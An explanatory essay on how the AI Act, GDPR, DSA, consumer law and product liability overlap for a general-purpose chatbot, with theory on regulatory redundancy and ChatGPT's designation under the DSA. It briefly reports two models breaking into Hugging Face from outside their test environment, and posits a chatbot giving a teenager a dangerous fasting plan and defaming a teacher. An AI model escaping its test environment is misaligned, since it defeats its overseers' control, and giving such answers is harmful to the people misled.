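# Overlapping and Conflicting Regulation of General-Purpose AI as a Source of Safety Gaps

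## The laws that apply to one chatbot and who enforces them

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. OpenAI's ChatGPT is a chatbot that runs on such models. In the European Union (EU), a chatbot like this can fall under several laws at once. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI specifically, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 governs the use of personal data, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 governs online platforms, search engines and other intermediaries. Consumer law also applies, and people who suffer harm can seek compensation under product liability law. Each law has its own enforcers, and a law and its enforcers together form a regime.

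Some people worry that this overlap leaves some risks outside every regime, lets companies pick the mildest regulator, or leads everyone to wait for someone else to act. Others think it protects people, because a second authority can step in when the first does nothing. In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) judged each EU digital law well targeted on its own but found that together they produce duplication and legal uncertainty. They wrote for a European Parliament committee that wanted to know how Europe could build a competitive AI industry, so the study is mostly about costs to companies and is weaker evidence on whether users end up unprotected. To judge that, we need to know which authority can act on what, and following a single product is the easiest way to find out.

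Suppose an American company with its EU headquarters in Dublin trains its own model and launches a chatbot built on it. The chatbot can search the web. Sixty million people in the EU use it every month, and some of them are children.

### Training

The GDPR applies first because the company collects text from billions of web pages, many of which contain personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Under Article 6, the company needs a legal basis for using this data. Asking everyone for consent is impractical at this scale, so developers usually rely on "legitimate interests". To use that basis, the company must have a lawful interest and need the data to pursue it, and the rights of the people in the data must not outweigh that interest. Data about health, religion or political opinions need a further exemption under Article 9.

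The company must also carry out a data protection impact assessment under Article 35 before it starts processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. In the assessment, the company describes the processing, explains why it is needed, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. If a high risk remains after those measures, the company must consult the data protection authority before going ahead.

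Which authority? Every EU country has one, and the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule puts a single authority in charge of a company's cross-border cases. This lead authority is the one in the country where the company has its main establishment, here the Irish Data Protection Commission. An ordinary case runs like this:

1. Someone in Madrid complains to the Spanish authority, which passes the case to Dublin.
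2. The Irish authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the authorities of the other countries concerned.
3. Those authorities have four weeks to raise a reasoned objection.
4. If the Irish authority does not accept an objection, the European Data Protection Board, where all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute by a binding vote.
5. The Irish authority issues the final decision, and it holds across the EU.

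The Spanish authority stays involved throughout, but it normally can't decide the case, and it can't object until the Irish authority issues a draft decision. If a company has no establishment in the EU, it has no lead authority, and each national authority can act against it separately.

The AI Act imposes few duties at this stage. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model or system reaches the market, according to the current text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act. However, one duty can apply before release. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A company must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of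 passing that threshold or learning that it will.

### Release of the model

Once the company puts its model on the EU market, it becomes a "provider" under the AI Act, and Article 53 applies. The company must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and give it to the authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must publish a summary of the content it trained on. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

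Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models, those "with systemic risk". Here the provider must:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

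The Commission alone enforces the model rules, through its AI Office. The AI Office can demand documents and test the model. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Enforcement of the Act's bans and its new transparency rules was due to begin the same day, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler, reports that the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers with models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to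 bring those models into compliance.

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It isn't obvious that OpenAI broke the Act's reporting duty, because a break-in at another company may or may not count as a serious incident. The legal definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment.

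### Launch of the chatbot

The AI Act classifies the chatbot as an "AI system" and applies different rules to it than to the model underneath it.

Article 50 requires the company to design the chatbot so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The company must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to add these marks to systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026. Anyone who uses the chatbot professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial.

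Article 5 bans some practices, two of which matter for a chatbot with young users. The company may not offer a system that distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, either by using manipulative or deceptive techniques or by exploiting a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Since 2 December 2026 the bans also cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider that never intended such output still breaks the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get it and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

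National market surveillance authorities, which also check product safety, enforce the Act for most AI systems. Because this company built both the model and the chatbot, only the AI Office supervises it under the Act. A shop that puts the same chatbot on its own website answers to its national authority, if that authority is operating. 高 noted that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission their single contact point for market surveillance, although the deadline had passed in August 2025.

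The Act's heaviest duties for AI systems, the "high-risk" rules, do not apply yet. They cover uses such as screening job applicants or grading students, and their requirements include risk management, human oversight and checks on data quality. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The stated reason was that the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. A general-purpose chatbot would mostly fall outside these rules anyway, unless someone used it for one of the listed purposes.

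It is harder to tell whether the DSA covers a chatbot. The DSA applies to intermediary services, which carry, store or help people find information that comes from others. A chatbot that only writes its own answers does not look much like such a service, while one that searches the web looks more like a search engine. The question has become pressing for ChatGPT. The DSA has applied to all intermediaries since 17 February 2024, according to European Sources Online. Its general duties are fairly light. Services must publish clear terms of use, name a contact point and report on their content moderation, and those that host users' content must let people flag illegal material. National authorities called "digital services coordinators" enforce these duties, and the coordinator of the country where the company has its main establishment normally takes the case.

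Much more follows once a platform or search engine reaches 45 million average monthly users in the EU and the Commission designates it as "very large". If the Commission does this for our company's chatbot, four articles matter most:

- Article 34: the company must assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year, and again before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on them.
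- Article 35: it must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks.
- Article 37: it must pay for a yearly independent audit.
- Article 40: it must give regulators, and researchers whom a coordinator has vetted, access to data for studying the risks.

For these extra duties the Commission is the sole enforcer, and it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

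"Systemic risk" has different meanings in the two laws. Under the DSA, it covers four kinds of harm that can arise from a very large service or its use: the spread of illegal content; damage to fundamental rights; damage to public debate, elections or public security; and gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and able to spread at scale through the products that others build. It must also significantly affect the EU market, through either the models' reach or harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Xinhua listed cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights as the risks that providers of these models must address.

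The DSA starts from the size of the service, while the AI Act starts from the capabilities of the model. A chatbot that worsens teenagers' eating disorders fits the DSA's list of systemic risks well but fits the AI Act's definition of systemic risk badly, since a much weaker model could do the same damage. A model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself fits the AI Act's definition well but the DSA's list badly.

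### A harmful answer

Now suppose a 14-year-old girl asks the chatbot how to lose weight quickly, and it gives her a plan for a near-total fast. Later in the same conversation, it falsely tells her that a teacher at her school has a conviction for assault. She follows the fasting plan and ends up in hospital.

The teacher has the simplest case. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, so the teacher can demand a correction and, in many circumstances, erasure under Article 17. If the company refuses, the teacher can complain to the local data protection authority, which will send the complaint to its counterpart in Dublin.

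The girl's parents can complain to the AI Office that the chatbot exploited her age, but one bad answer probably would not prove a breach of Article 5. The Office would have to show that the system exploits children's vulnerability and materially distorts their behaviour, and a pattern of such conversations would be much better evidence. If the model is one with systemic risk, the girl's hospital stay may be a serious incident that the company has to report. The parents have fewer options against the company as a model provider, because the section of the Act on supervising model providers gives a right of complaint only to "downstream providers", the companies that build products on the model.

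The family cannot get a ruling on a single answer under the DSA either, but the Commission can ask whether the company foresaw this kind of harm to minors in its risk assessment and did enough about it.

If the company advertised the chatbot as safe for teenagers, a national consumer authority could treat the claim as misleading under consumer law. The parents could also sue for compensation, arguing that the chatbot was a defective product. New EU product liability rules expressly cover software, but they apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

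Data protection, AI, platform and consumer authorities could each investigate the same conversation, and a civil court could also hear a claim about it.

| Regime | Whom it binds | Harm it targets | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models; providers and professional users of AI systems | Harm from AI to health, safety and fundamental rights | AI Office for models and some systems; national market surveillance authorities for other systems | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for the bans; €15 million or 3% for model and transparency duties |
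| GDPR | Any organisation that decides how to use personal data, or handles them for another | Misuse of personal data | National data protection authorities, with one lead authority in cross-border cases | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| DSA | Online intermediaries, with extra duties for very large platforms and search engines | Illegal content and, for very large services, harm to society | National digital services coordinators; the Commission for the extra duties | 6% of worldwide turnover |
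| Consumer law | Businesses that deal with consumers | Misleading or aggressive selling and unfair terms | National consumer authorities and courts | Varies by country; in coordinated cross-border cases the ceiling must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned |
| Product liability law | Manufacturers, including software developers, and importers | Injury and damage from defective products | Civil courts, when an injured person sues | No fine; compensation for the harm |

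Where the table gives both a sum and a percentage, the higher figure is the ceiling for large companies.

### Why the laws add up

None of these laws stops the others from applying. The usual legal wording is that one law applies "without prejudice" to another, meaning that it leaves the other in full force. Article 2(9) of the AI Act uses this phrase for consumer protection and product safety rules. Under Article 2(7), the Act also leaves the GDPR unaffected, except for two provisions that allow extra uses of personal data, one for detecting and correcting bias and the other for supervised test environments. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* reproduces a similar clause in the DSA, which covers EU laws on other aspects of intermediary services.

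In practice this means that compliance with one law is no defence under another. Our company may publish a perfect summary of its training data under Article 53 of the AI Act and still lack a legal basis for those data under the GDPR. IAPP's *EU Digital Laws* (2026), a comparison from an association of privacy professionals, traces this to the different logic of the two laws: the AI Act is mainly a product safety law and the GDPR protects a fundamental right. The same holds for paperwork. Some users of high-risk systems will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights, and IAPP notes that this assessment should complement the GDPR's impact assessment and not replace it. (This year's amendments at least let them cross-refer from one to the other.)

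Penalties can also add up. Article 99 of the AI Act requires an authority setting a fine to take account of fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct under other laws, which implies that more than one law can apply at a time.

This arrangement is weakest where the AI Act meets the DSA. Article 2(5) of the AI Act preserves only the DSA's rules on when intermediaries are liable for other people's content and does not mention the risk duties of very large services. Those duties appear in a recital, which is explanatory text before the articles that guides interpretation but is not binding by itself. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 118*, when a company embeds a model in a designated very large service, the authorities should presume that the company has met the matching AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover.

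## Overlap, conflict and safety gap defined

Whether the presumption in Recital 118 leaves anyone unprotected depends on what counts as a gap, and people use that word differently. In the October 2025 European Parliament study, Graux and colleagues compared the AI Act with eight other EU digital laws and the EU's general product safety framework, and sorted the interactions into overlaps, gaps and inconsistencies.

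The labels suited a brief about competitiveness. Graux and colleagues analysed the laws and reviewed published literature, and they warned that the AI Act was too new to evaluate its overall effectiveness. A gap identified this way is something missing from the legal texts, and other evidence is needed to find out whether people are harmed as a result. Their comparison also left out consumer law and AI liability, which are two of the routes open to the family of the girl who followed the chatbot's fasting plan.

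So the study's labels need some adjustment before they can be used to assess safety. An overlap that costs a company money may be what protects its users, and a gap in one law may not matter if another law covers the same risk.

### Duplication, inconsistency and conflict

Overlap means that two or more regimes apply to the same conduct or the same risk. Regimes can share one without sharing the other. When a company collects web text to train a model, the GDPR and the AI Act both apply to that conduct, but the GDPR protects the people in the data, while the AI Act requires the company to publish a summary of the data. When a chatbot gives a child dangerous dieting advice, the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerable people and the DSA's duty to assess risks to minors (if the DSA applies) target the same risk. But the ban regulates what the system does to people, and the duty regulates how the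 company manages its service.

Duplication is an overlap in which two laws require much the same work, as the GDPR and the AI Act do with their impact assessments. Graux and colleagues found that these assessments differ in scope, procedure and supervision, so a company may have to describe one system twice to two authorities. Xiong, Wang and colleagues, in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, similarly found that redundancy among government bodies raised contractors' compliance costs in Chinese public-private partnerships. Duplication burdens companies, but it doesn't make anyone less safe unless the paperwork takes staff away from safety work.

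*A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), written for the Parliament's consumer committee, makes a related distinction between administrative simplification and substantive changes in the Commission's plans to streamline digital law. Merging two forms removes duplication, but it may also remove protection if the merged form drops a question that only one of them contained.

Inconsistency means that two laws treat the same thing differently, as the DSA and the AI Act do with "systemic risk". A company can still comply with both by assessing both sets of risks.

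A conflict exists when meeting a duty under one regime makes it harder or impossible to meet a duty under another. "Harder" here means that complying with one law directly interferes with complying with the other, not just that it uses up money the company could have spent on the other, since every legal duty does that. One way to check is to ask whether a company with unlimited money and lawyers could comply fully with both laws. If it could, it faces duplication or inconsistency. If it would still have to choose, it faces a conflict. For example, no amount of money would let a company comply with both a law that orders it to keep all conversations for a year, so that safety investigators can read them, and a law that orders it to delete them after thirty days.

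### When a risk becomes a safety gap

A safety gap is a risk of serious harm that no authority has both the power and the practical ability to address in time.

"Serious harm" excludes breaches that do little harm. A chatbot that gets a politician's birthday wrong may break the GDPR's accuracy rule, but it does not create a safety gap. "No authority" means that a risk one law fails to cover is not a gap if an authority can act on it under another law. If the DSA turned out not to cover a chatbot, there would still be no gap for any risk that the AI Office or a consumer authority could deal with.

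"Power" means legal competence, and "practical ability" means having everything else an authority needs: staff, expertise and access to the company's data. An authority that exists only in law has power but lacks practical ability.

"In time" means before the harm happens or, if it is already happening, before it spreads or becomes irreversible. A slow case is therefore not necessarily a gap. Suppose an authority takes three years to decide whether a chatbot endangered teenagers. If another authority made the company fix the chatbot in the first month, the remaining 35 months are a legal burden but not a safety gap. If the chatbot kept giving the same advice for three years and nobody could stop it sooner, there was a gap from the start.

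An authority may also have the power and ability to act but fail to do so. Strictly, this is an enforcement failure, not a gap. It may result from defensive paralysis, meaning inaction caused by uncertainty about which rules apply or who should act, or from deference, where one law or authority treats a risk as dealt with because another covers it. Deference is harmless as long as the other authority actually addresses the risk. Over time, though, an enforcement failure can become a gap. An authority that leaves AI cases to others for years has little reason to hire people who understand AI, and it may no longer be able to act when it wants to.

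### The case for a second authority

The best-known defence of overlap is the political scientist Martin Landau's 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. It opens with a flight that developed rudder trouble, which the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft. Landau concluded that airliners are reliable because they have so much spare capacity. He thought public administrators should learn from this instead of treating every duplicate as waste.

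Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post on military procurement, reproduces a passage in which Landau relied on a result by the mathematician John von Neumann. Each added backup reduces the chance that the whole system fails by multiplication. If each part fails half the time, two parts both fail a quarter of the time and three all fail an eighth of the time. Landau also thought that overlap helps people notice mistakes. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes his argument that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors. This may matter more for regulators than the arithmetic, because if only one authority ever looks at a chatbot, nobody can notice what it missed.

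Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, give an example of how overlap can act as insurance. If the US agency in charge of offshore drilling fails to enforce its safety standards, a Coast Guard inspection of the rig may still find the problem. They list other possible benefits, including better expertise, useful competition between agencies and room for compromise. Some scholars add that companies find it harder to capture several agencies than one.

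Freeman and Rossi still dislike the word "redundancy", because it lumps together four arrangements that work differently:

- overlapping functions, where agencies do essentially the same job, as the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission do in competition law;
- related assignments, where each agency handles its own slice of a problem, as fifteen federal agencies do in food safety;
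- interacting assignments, where agencies with different missions must cooperate on one task, such as guarding a border that runs through a nature reserve;
- concurrence, where every agency must agree before anything happens, as when a power line crosses federal land.

Only overlapping functions provide something close to a backup, where one authority can act if another does not. A data protection authority and a consumer authority come close to this when a company misleads people about what it does with their conversations, since either could stop the practice. The AI Office and the national market surveillance authorities mostly have related assignments. If a country has not set up its authority, the AI Office does not automatically take over that authority's cases. The number of authorities responsible for a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to how many backups there are.

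Jacob Gersen's *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006) uses "underlap" to mean the opposite of overlap: the statutes, taken together, leave part of a field to no agency. A legislature can create both at once, for example by giving three agencies authority over one risk and no agency authority over a closely related one.

### How a second authority can backfire

Landau's aircraft parts do not know about each other. Regulators do, and most objections to Landau start from there.

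William Buzbee's *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003) compares shared regulatory power to a common pasture. If many regulators could act on a problem but none is clearly responsible for it, whoever acts bears the cost and the political trouble, while the others can share the benefit. Each may therefore leave the problem alone. The public also struggles to work out whom to blame. According to Freeman and Rossi, the legal scholar Jason Marisam went further in 2011, arguing that when two agencies are given the same job, the most common result is that one gives it up.

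*Regulatory thickets*, by Barbieri and Konrad, presents a game-theoretic model in which authorities with competing or overlapping powers regulate too much, especially when their positions are extreme or opposed. Others expect too little regulation, and the disagreement probably depends on what authorities gain by acting. An authority that gains prestige from a large fine has reason to act quickly, while one that expects an expensive lawsuit has reason to wait for another authority to act. Both incentives exist in AI cases, so we cannot tell from theory alone which is stronger.

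Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, modelled the choice from the legislature's side, with agencies that have their own policy preferences and decide how hard to work. Redundancy can help a legislature whose agencies do not share its goals, because it no longer depends on a single agency. It helps less if even one agency already wants roughly what the legislature wants. When agencies leave the work to each other, several can do worse than one. Ting also found that a legislature may not need redundancy if it can take the job away from a bad agency. EU lawmakers have no quick way to replace a lead authority under the GDPR, so backup agencies may be more useful there than in Ting's model.

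After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans wanted more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that adding guards as backups could make the sites less secure in three ways. A common-mode error is a single fault that disables all the backups together. Social shirking means that people slack off because they expect others to do the job. Overcompensation means that people take bigger risks because they feel protected.

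Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* illustrates the common-mode problem with aircraft engines. A plane with four engines is less likely than one with two to lose all its engines separately, but it is more likely to have an engine fire, and one fire can destroy the plane. Among guards, an infiltrator is the equivalent of the fire. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a guard force that kept hiring whenever security seemed too low. Security rose at first, then fell because managers could not supervise the recruits and attackers found it easier to get someone inside. Shirking wasted effort and made the decline worse. Overcompensation did not cause a decline by itself, but it left the system more exposed to common-mode errors. The model is simplified and uses no field data, so the results show that these mechanisms can occur, but not how often they do.

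Regulators share sources of information, and several EU duties rely on what a company reports about its own product. Graux and colleagues point out that providers largely decide for themselves whether a system is high-risk under the AI Act, and have an incentive to understate the risk. If three authorities rely on the same understated assessment, all three can make the same mistake.

### An illustrative calculation

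The numbers here are invented only to show how the mechanisms compare. Suppose one authority, working alone, has a 50% chance of catching a given harm. If a second authority is equally good and works independently, both will miss the harm 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time, so together they catch it 75% of the time.

| Situation | Each authority catches | Harm caught overall |
|---|---|---|
| One authority | 50% | 50% |
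| Two independent authorities | 50% | 75% |
| Two authorities, each relaxing because of the other | 25% | 44% |
| Two authorities at the break-even point | 29% | 50% |
| One authority relying on a company report that omits the risk 40% of the time | 50% of what is reported | 30% |
| Two authorities relying on the same report | 50% of what is reported | 45% |

If each authority's chance of catching a harm falls to 25% because it counts on the other, both miss the harm 0.75 × 0.75 = 56% of the time. One authority that took full responsibility would miss it 50% of the time. The break-even point is about 29% each, so each authority can lose roughly two-fifths of its effectiveness before the two together do worse than one.

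Relying on a shared report cuts the share of harms that two authorities catch from 75% to 45%, which is below the 50% that one authority catches with its own sources. The second authority still helps, because a single authority relying on the same report would catch only 30%. But however many authorities read the report, together they cannot catch more than 60% of the harms, because the other 40% are not in it. An authority with its own source of information, such as complaints or tests of the model, would add more than several that read the same document.

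How much would authorities really relax? Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, derived a condition for this. Several monitors watch for an error, and all of them suffer a penalty B if everyone misses it. Let p be the chance that there is an error, n the number of monitors and q the chance that any one of them misses it. Each monitor weighs the expected penalty, p × q^n × B when all behave alike, against c(q), the cost of monitoring well enough to keep the miss rate down to q. In equilibrium each monitor stops at the point where a little more effort would cost as much as it saves:

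p × q^(n−1) × B = −c′(q)

Here −c′(q) is the marginal cost of reducing the miss rate. Adding monitors always raises q, because each monitor becomes less careful. The system as a whole still improves if the marginal cost falls more than 1% for every 1% rise in q, since monitors then have little reason to relax beyond a small amount. If the marginal cost falls more slowly, each monitor relaxes a lot and the system gets worse.

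In the borderline case, c(q) = −k ln q, where k is a constant. The equilibrium condition then becomes q^n = k/(pB), which does not depend on the number of monitors. If one authority misses half of all harms, two will each miss 71% and together still miss half. The government therefore pays for a second authority and gets no extra safety, as the break-even row of the table shows.

In Cheng's analysis, monitors can adjust their effort by small amounts, and all of them bear a loss when something goes wrong. Authorities often have to decide simply whether to open an investigation, and the blame for a missed harm may fall on only one of them, or on none.

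*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) showed that the effect of adding guards depends heavily on how much each guard is assumed to relax when others are present. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and every additional guard lowers each guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so that it reaches zero with six guards. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard reduced the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. The guards' combined effectiveness then peaked at around 92%, compared with 84% in Sagan's version, and never fell to zero. With a reduction of 5%, it rose to almost 100% and stayed there for any plausible number of guards.

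Bunn also thought that adding guards could make each guard more effective. Guards who expect to lose a fight may run away, while a larger force may stand its ground, and its members can check on each other. Similarly, a small data protection authority might be more willing to take on a very large company if other authorities were investigating it too. Bunn had no public data on the strength of any of these effects and recommended measuring them in mock attacks. Regulators such as the AI Office can't be tested this way, so the closest substitute is the enforcement record.

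### Finding out whether overlap is the cause

When a gap appears in a field with several regimes, the number of regimes may not be the cause. The test is whether the gap would remain if only one regime applied and the company, the product and the authority's staff stayed the same.

Suppose the Irish Data Protection Commission has been investigating a chatbot for two years without a decision. If the delay is because it has five investigators for forty cases, it would be just as slow without the AI Act and the DSA, so overlap is not the cause. If it paused the case to see whether the AI Office would act, overlap caused the delay, because it would have moved faster on its own. If a consumer authority made the company fix the chatbot in the meantime, overlap protected users, who would have been worse off under the GDPR alone.

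The GDPR's one-stop-shop complicates the question because several authorities enforce the same law. If other authorities object to a lead authority's draft decision and cause a delay, that delay would remain even if every other regime were removed. It is evidence about authorities sharing power, which bears on the theories of Buzbee and Sagan, but not evidence that the GDPR and the AI Act interfere with each other. Separating the two problems requires also asking whether the gap would remain if one authority enforced this law alone.

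American financial regulation before the reforms of 2010 shows why the answers can differ within one system. As Freeman and Rossi recount, five federal agencies supervised different sectors, and critics called the arrangement both duplicative and badly inadequate. Some financial institutions that were not banks escaped regulation altogether, and merging the five agencies would not have fixed that unless Congress had also extended the law to cover them. But no agency was responsible for the whole of the new conglomerates that spread across several sectors, and a single supervisor might have seen the risk building up in them.

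Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, warn against confusing overlap with a lack of coordination. Authorities can share everything they know or fail to communicate, whether their powers are identical or completely separate. If the problem is that they didn't share information, taking away one authority's powers is an ill-suited remedy. Freeman and Rossi generally prefer coordination to merger because it can reduce friction between authorities while preserving the chance that one will catch what another misses.

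Besides poor coordination, four rival causes come up often enough to need checking in every case:

- Missing powers: no law lets any authority demand the information or order the change that would remove the risk.
- Few staff: the authority has the power but lacks the people or technical knowledge to use it.
- Political pressure: a government, or a trading partner, makes it costly for the authority to act.
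- Slow courts: the authority has acted, but the company's appeal delays the effect for years.

Some of these problems predate the overlap. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, which Graux and colleagues reproduce in part, the Commission already listed authorities' lack of powers, procedures and resources as a problem, separate from legal uncertainty and complexity. Other problems would exist no matter how few laws there were. For example, Graux and colleagues question whether the AI Office can be fully independent and do its job properly while it sits inside the Commission without its own legal personality or a protected budget, and repealing the DSA would not change those arrangements.

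The causes also make each other worse. An authority with few staff has more reason to hope that another authority will take a difficult case, and disputes over who is in charge take up its staff's time. In such cases, it is useful to estimate how much of the delay would disappear under a single regime. Authorities rarely publish their reasons for leaving a case alone, so the best evidence is usually indirect: an authority's statement that it is waiting for another, a case that restarts just after another authority declines to act, or different treatment of similar companies where fewer laws applied.

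## Risks that no legal category covers or that one law leaves to another

Several laws can apply to a product without imposing the one duty that would have addressed a particular harm. Sometimes the product doesn't fit the category that triggers the duty. In other cases, the drafters of one law left the risk to another law, which may regulate it badly. Both problems arise with ChatGPT. The European Commission took ten months to decide whether a chatbot is a search engine.

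### What the DSA counts as a search engine

The DSA's systemic-risk duties bind only very large online platforms and very large online search engines. A service that is neither has no such duties, even with 100 million users. For a chatbot, a lot therefore depends on Article 3(j), the DSA's definition of an online search engine. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, tested ChatGPT against this definition, which has four parts:

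- The service must be an intermediary service.
- It must let people search, in principle, all websites, or all websites in one language.
- People must be able to ask about any subject, by keyword, voice, phrase or other input.
- It must return results "in any format" in which people can find information related to their request.

A chatbot with web access meets the last three criteria fairly easily. Website owners can opt out of ChatGPT's search, but the words "in principle" allow for such exclusions. Google is undoubtedly a search engine, though it indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages. "Any format" seems to include a paragraph of prose, and Google and Bing now show AI-written summaries with their results. Recital 119 of the AI Act supports the same reading. It describes a chatbot that searches the web, combines the results with its existing knowledge and writes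 a single answer, and it recognises that such a system can provide a search engine under the DSA.

The term "intermediary service" fits chatbots awkwardly. The DSA recognises three types: services that transmit information, services that store it briefly to speed up transmission, and hosting services, which store information provided by users at their request. The DSA doesn't say which type a search engine is, but all three handle other people's information, while a chatbot writes its own text. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, the legal scholar Marco Bassini points out that the category assumes a provider that is neutral towards the content and has no editorial responsibility for it. A chatbot that condenses ten news articles into three sentences has to choose what to leave out. If it answers from its training alone, there may be no identifiable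 source page.

Lorente and Gardhouse respond to a version of this objection from 2023, in which Hacker and colleagues argued that a chatbot does not host anything because its users ask for information but do not provide it. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a host can lose its legal status by ceasing to be neutral, for example by promoting its users' content, and a chatbot goes further than that by writing the content itself.

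Lorente and Gardhouse accept this for the chatbot's answers, but reply that OpenAI also stores users' prompts and "custom GPTs", which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users build and can share with everyone. Custom GPTs are a good example of hosting, because people upload instructions and files and expect them to stay there. The argument from prompts is weaker, because people who type a question mostly want an answer. If an implied request for storage were enough, almost any online service that keeps a history would be a host.

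Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), by Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi, argues from the purpose of the law and urges the Commission to look at what a service does rather than how it works. The Commission had already reasoned this way in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million and had to decide who counted as the "provider". Someone looking up symptoms faces similar risks whether Google returns links or ChatGPT writes an answer. This is a good reason to regulate chatbots, but a less convincing way to read the definition in Article 3(j), which lawmakers wrote before chatbots were popular. No court had applied that definition to generative AI when the piece was published.

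The Commission could instead have classified ChatGPT as an online platform, meaning a hosting service that spreads users' information to the public. Private chats do not meet that definition. Custom GPTs probably do, but it is unknown how many people use them. Platform law also gives companies a "safe harbour" from liability for content that their users uploaded. According to *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026), extending that protection to a chatbot would suggest that the model's output belongs to somebody else. The teacher whom a chatbot falsely accused of assault could then have trouble holding anyone responsible.

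### How the Commission designated ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search feature in October 2024. A year later, it reported that the feature had averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to 30 September 2025, almost three times the threshold. The Commission said it was assessing the figure and at one point aimed to finish in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*.

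It took five months longer than that. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. By then, OpenAI was reporting 159.1 million users. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) compares this with 364 million for Google Search and 119 million for Bing, until then the only two services in the category. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* notes that ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to face the DSA's strictest duties.

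The European Commission gave brief public reasoning. *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as an AI system that responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and concludes that it is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. The announcement does not address the neutrality objection.

OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. These include publishing a searchable record of advertisements, because ChatGPT began showing them in Europe this summer. The Commission supervises compliance with help from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator and digital services coordinator.

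OpenAI's first duty to assess systemic risks will therefore come about fifteen months after it first reported a figure far above the threshold. Enforcement would take longer still. According to PPC Land, the Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024, began investigating it that October and fined it €200 million in May 2026. At the same pace, a fine against OpenAI would come in August 2028. OpenAI may fix problems long before then, since a company under investigation has good reason to.

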